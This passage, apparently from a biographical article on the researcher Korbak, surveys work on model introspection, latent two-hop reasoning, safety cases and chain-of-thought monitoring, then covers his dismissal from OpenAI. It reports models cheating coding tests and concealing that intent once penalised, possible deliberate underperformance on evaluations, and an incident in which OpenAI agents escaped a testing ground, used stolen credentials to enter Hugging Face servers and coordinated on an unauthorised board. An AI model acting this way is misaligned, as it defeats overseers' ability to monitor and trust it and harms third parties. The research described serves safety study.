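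The best evidence in favour comes from altering a model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept while Claude was running and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. An outside observer who saw only the prompt could not tell. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported an injection that had not happened. Finetuning has raised the detection rate in other models to as much as 95.5%.

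It is less clear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept with an unusual prompt instead of a change to its internals. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, which suggests that they detect something odd without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models. They accept that Binder and colleagues showed that models have access to information an outsider lacks, but not that a model monitors its own states. They also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which models were finetuned to give random weights to different factors in a decision, and then accurately reported those weights.

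For safety, it matters more whether asking a model tells developers anything they could not learn from a record of its behaviour. Most recent tests suggest that it doesn't. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were given a history of their own measured behaviour and asked to predict more of it. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, while another model's predictions from the same history reached 0.28. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which makes a direct comparison with *Looking Inward*, a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one pair of models did show an advantage on their own behaviour in one task. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage when models predict whether their own answers will be right. The 2024 result therefore holds for short answers after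 special training, but it has not led to a way to learn about a model's goals by asking it.

### Reasoning without writing it down

In self-simulation, a model internally produces an answer and then examines it. Whether models can take such steps silently also matters for oversight, because if they had to write out any complicated reasoning, people could read their plans.

Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who contributed equally, worked with Evans on *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024; revised 2025), which tested whether language models can combine two facts without writing out the steps. They finetuned four models on invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall each fact and mostly answered correctly when allowed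 to write out the steps, but otherwise did no better than chance.

One possible reason was where the model stored the two facts. A model processes text through a series of layers, so if the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, the model has already passed that layer when it needs the fact. The researchers used training to put the facts in the right order, but it made no difference. Training the model to represent the missing link, Hay, internally made no difference either.

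Experiments with different facts made this result less reassuring for oversight. Models could connect two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also connect an invented fact with a real one from pretraining, for instance that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala and that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out any reasoning. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it still failed on many questions where it knew both facts.

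Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can reason without writing out their steps, and that an experimenter could easily have found a limit or an ability that wasn't real. They recommend testing oversight directly, by giving a model a harmful task and seeing whether a monitor that reads its written reasoning catches it. By then, Korbak was also working on that kind of monitoring.

### Arguing that a system is safe

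A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is meant to provide the reasons for considering the system safe, which test results alone don't give. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other dangerous industries followed.

Goemans and colleagues, seven authors including Korbak, drafted a template for one part of such a case: whether an AI system would help people carry out cyberattacks. They chose an inability argument, which holds that the system could not do serious harm even without safeguards. One branch of it runs like this:

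1. The top claim is that deploying the system creates no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides this into familiar kinds of attack and new ones.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One claim is that the system cannot help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
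3. Proxy tasks replace the real attack. In these exercises, the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The claim becomes that a non-expert using the AI system would score below an apprentice.
4. To show that the exercises and the pass mark are suitable, the developer cites expert opinion and experiments in which people at both levels try the tasks with only internet search.
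5. The developer then runs the tests and presents the scores, an independent review, and records of how hard the testers tried to get the system's best performance.

New kinds of attack don't fit this scheme, because nobody can list them in advance. The developer instead promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency.

An obvious weakness is that the list in step 2 may be incomplete. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest attacks first, since a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for AI systems than for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. Some attack methods are also secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national security agencies. They call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge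 for safety cases.

Tests can also make a system look weaker than it is if testers use poor prompts or leave out tools that a real attacker would add. The template calls for the best known techniques, including finetuning, and for cautious pass marks that leave room for later improvements. A model with situational awareness might also underperform on purpose. According to the template, this was very unlikely for models that existed in 2024, and finetuning on correct solutions should expose it in most cases, although finetuning can miss hidden abilities.

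A company writing a safety case for a product it wants to release could also choose tasks the product does badly on, and would be reluctant to withdraw the product later. The template lists both problems among its "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail, and proposes outside checks on the choice of tasks. This makes a biased argument easier to spot, but only if the company shows it to someone who can reject it.

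Even an honest safety case can be weaker than it seems. The template treats each claim as simply true or false, but comes with a suggestion to add probabilities. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten hold is about 60%. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches a similar argument, warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems.

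Inability arguments also stop working once a system passes the tests. Its developer then has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the system will not misuse its abilities, and both are harder to show. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed interest in safety cases by 2024. In November 2026, weeks after dismissing Korbak, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them, along with required reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. The idea was widespread by then, so the announcement is not evidence that the template influenced OpenAI.

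## Monitoring models' reasoning at OpenAI, and the dispute over his dismissal

Reading a model's reasoning helps with oversight only if the reasoning reveals what the model is going to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (2025) examines when it does. The paper uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour, here mainly by reading its chain of thought. Its two lead authors were Korbak, then at the UK institute, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Their roughly forty co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

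### Why written reasoning can reveal a plan

Most language models have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning they can take before they have to write something. To reason for longer, a model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, using the chain of thought as working memory. If a task is hard enough, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in the text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, but this is only a tendency that further training could change.

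Korbak, Balesni and colleagues expect that many of the most harmful things a model could do, such as a long act of sabotage, would be hard enough to need written reasoning. However, the two-hop experiments had already shown that models can take some reasoning steps without writing them down.

The best evidence at the time came from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that was learning to program and sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to do this. A weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. Reasoning can also show an intention that the model hasn't yet acted on, or reveal that a model did well on a safety test because it recognised that it was being tested.

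### What could destroy it

The paper's title includes the word "fragile" because ordinary decisions that developers make for other reasons could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward readable reasoning, so with enough of it the text could drift away from normal language. In his thesis, Korbak had valued the KL penalty partly because it keeps a model's output close to human writing. Rewarding polished final answers or shorter reasoning could also change what a model writes before it answers. Some researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor little or nothing to read.

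Developers might also train the reasoning itself to look harmless. Baker and colleagues penalised their model for thinking about cheating. The model stopped writing about it but still cheated to some extent, and monitoring its reasoning no longer revealed this.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability with standard tests, publish the results for each model, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. If a late stage of training makes the reasoning less informative, for example, the developer could go back to an earlier version. These requests are mild, since the paper presents monitoring as one safeguard among several and doesn't ask anyone to give up a design.

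### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

Critics can point to good evidence that models' written reasoning misrepresents why they gave an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, so in most of them someone reading the reasoning would have got the wrong explanation.

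The reply is that a monitor needs only a warning sign, not the full explanation, and only for behaviour that matters. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down because this takes almost no thought, but planning a break-in takes a great deal of thought. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that monitors work better when misbehaviour is difficult enough that the model has to reason about it in writing.

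This answers the objection for models that still need to write in order to plan. The answer gets weaker as models improve, because tasks that once took a page of written reasoning may come to need none. Also, while a written plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so a safety case that relied on it alone would be weak.

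### Monitorability in late 2026

At the end of 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* that most of the leading models they tested were fairly monitorable, and that the amount of reinforcement learning then in use had not materially reduced their monitorability.

Ten months later, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's oversight bodies, warned that the monitorability of the most advanced models was degrading. It mentioned a drop in OpenAI's "Astra-class" models and quoted Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI scientist and co-author of the 2025 paper, who had called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The letter argues a case and doesn't give the size or cause of the drop, but Pachocki's remark suggests that OpenAI's own leadership shared the worry.

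In 2025 Korbak and his co-authors asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In the letter, he, Wang and Balesni also go further, saying that as long as companies depend on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further. A company might find this hard to do alone, because a rival with less readable but more capable models could overtake it. The three therefore want the whole industry to coordinate, and Balesni had been working on commitments between companies.

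Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee that a company's monitoring works. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its agents. METR announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

### His work at OpenAI

Korbak joined OpenAI to work on monitorability. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that he also co-wrote the company's safety strategy, looked for the cause of the drop in the Astra-class models, and was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

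He also co-wrote two papers in 2026. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* is about training AI agents to signal when they do something they shouldn't. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that current models have only limited control over what they write in their reasoning, which is good news for monitoring.

The Hugging Face incident led to METR's investigation. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, in search of information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a message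 board they had no permission to use.

OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR took no payment. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. METR published the results on 26 August and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

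That statement covers what METR published. The later dispute concerns what Korbak and others communicated privately, about which there is much less public information.

### From the first report to OpenAI's reply

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. It reported an allegation that the three researchers had passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the same day that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that the company had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

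On 8 October the three researchers published their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak also gave his own account on X, which Forlini (2026) quotes at length in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. He says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He also says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

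OpenAI replied on 9 October, also on X, that it had dismissed the three after a thorough investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the breach was.

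METR lists no post about the dismissals up to 5 November. As of early December, there appears to be no other public statement from METR about them and no announcement of Korbak's next job.

### The case for each side

A company can give an employee the job of talking to an outside evaluator and still limit what the employee may share. These limits matter most after a break-in, when the details could help another attacker. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An employer also has ordinary reasons not to publish the findings of a personnel investigation. If OpenAI's account is right, its vagueness is unsatisfying but not suspicious. But its public statements are too general for outsiders to judge how serious the violations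 were.

Korbak's side can argue that OpenAI gave him a role that made frequent contact with METR unavoidable, then dismissed him over that contact. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. They say he made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time, and that close communication was essential to building trust with the investigators. They also complain that nobody at OpenAI asked them about a rumour about a board-level memo before it spread. An employer that dismisses someone for breaking a rule is normally expected to say which rule, and Korbak says OpenAI never did so in writing.

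The other two cases make it harder to explain all three dismissals the same way. Balesni says he discussed the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case did not involve evaluators, so neither sharing too much with METR nor OpenAI punishing people for talking to METR would explain it. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident, which she says she reported within minutes.

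### What was shared, under which rules, and why he lost his job

Almost nothing is public about what Korbak told METR. The *Journal*'s allegation that confidential information was shared doesn't identify any document or message, and Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The three researchers deny one specific leak, to *The Information*, which reported on 1 September on concerns about monitoring the Astra model. They say they had no motive, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak's messages to METR would settle most of this, and METR could say whether it received anything it shouldn't have.

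The two sides also disagree about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear and its procedures established, while the researchers describe rules that were still changing during the investigation. They could both be partly right if OpenAI had a general policy on confidential information but nobody had worked out how it applied to an investigator on the premises. The relevant evidence would be the dated policies, OpenAI's agreement with METR, and any messages in which a manager approved or refused a disclosure, none of which is public. In their letter, the researchers say they don't believe they went outside the mandates of their jobs, which is different from saying that no one broke a rule.

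Korbak's post doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation for the dismissal, but it is more specific. The phrase in his post, "the way I communicated with METR", may be just what OpenAI means by mishandling sensitive information. The remaining dispute is over whether the breach was a pretext. ABC News quotes Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", and Wang has called the circumstances suspicious. The letter doesn't include that accusation. Its argument is that the dismissals frighten the remaining staff, which could be true whatever OpenAI's motive was.

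Showing that OpenAI's stated reason was a pretext would require knowing how the company treated other employees who shared similar information, and whether anyone had objected to Korbak's safety work before the investigation into him began. An independent reviewer with access to OpenAI's file and the researchers' correspondence could answer both questions. The public record is not enough to conclude either that Korbak committed serious misconduct or that OpenAI dismissed him for his views.

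### The three recommendations and what followed

The letter ends with three recommendations to OpenAI:

1. Keep its public commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and don't use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from it.
2. Preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models.
3. Support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

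OpenAI has partly carried out the first. On 16 November it announced METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This is evidence against the three researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI wanted to discourage its employees from informal contact with evaluators.

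Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study models during training, testing and use within the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their questions is whether a monitor could detect reasoning about undermining safety measures, which is close to Korbak's own subject. Apollo's access is limited, but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the limits publicly. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

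This is less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September, when he pledged to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme falls far short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as meeting different commitments, the White House Accord, and thought that claim plausible. The pilot could still grow into what Altman described, but for now it gives evaluators only restricted access for fixed periods.

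According to The News International, OpenAI said in its 9 October statement that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, and pointed to its own investments, publications and public tests. OpenAI thus agreed in principle, but the letter had asked for a more demanding commitment, to refrain from developments that make its models harder to monitor even before its competitors agree to do the same.

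In the same statement, OpenAI said that it encourages critical debate about safety and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. This comes close to the public reassurance the researchers wanted, though employees may judge it by what happened to their colleagues. OpenAI has also begun to write rules for discussions between employees and the new assessors. Those rules apply to a formal programme that began after Korbak left, so they can't show what he was allowed to say to METR in August.
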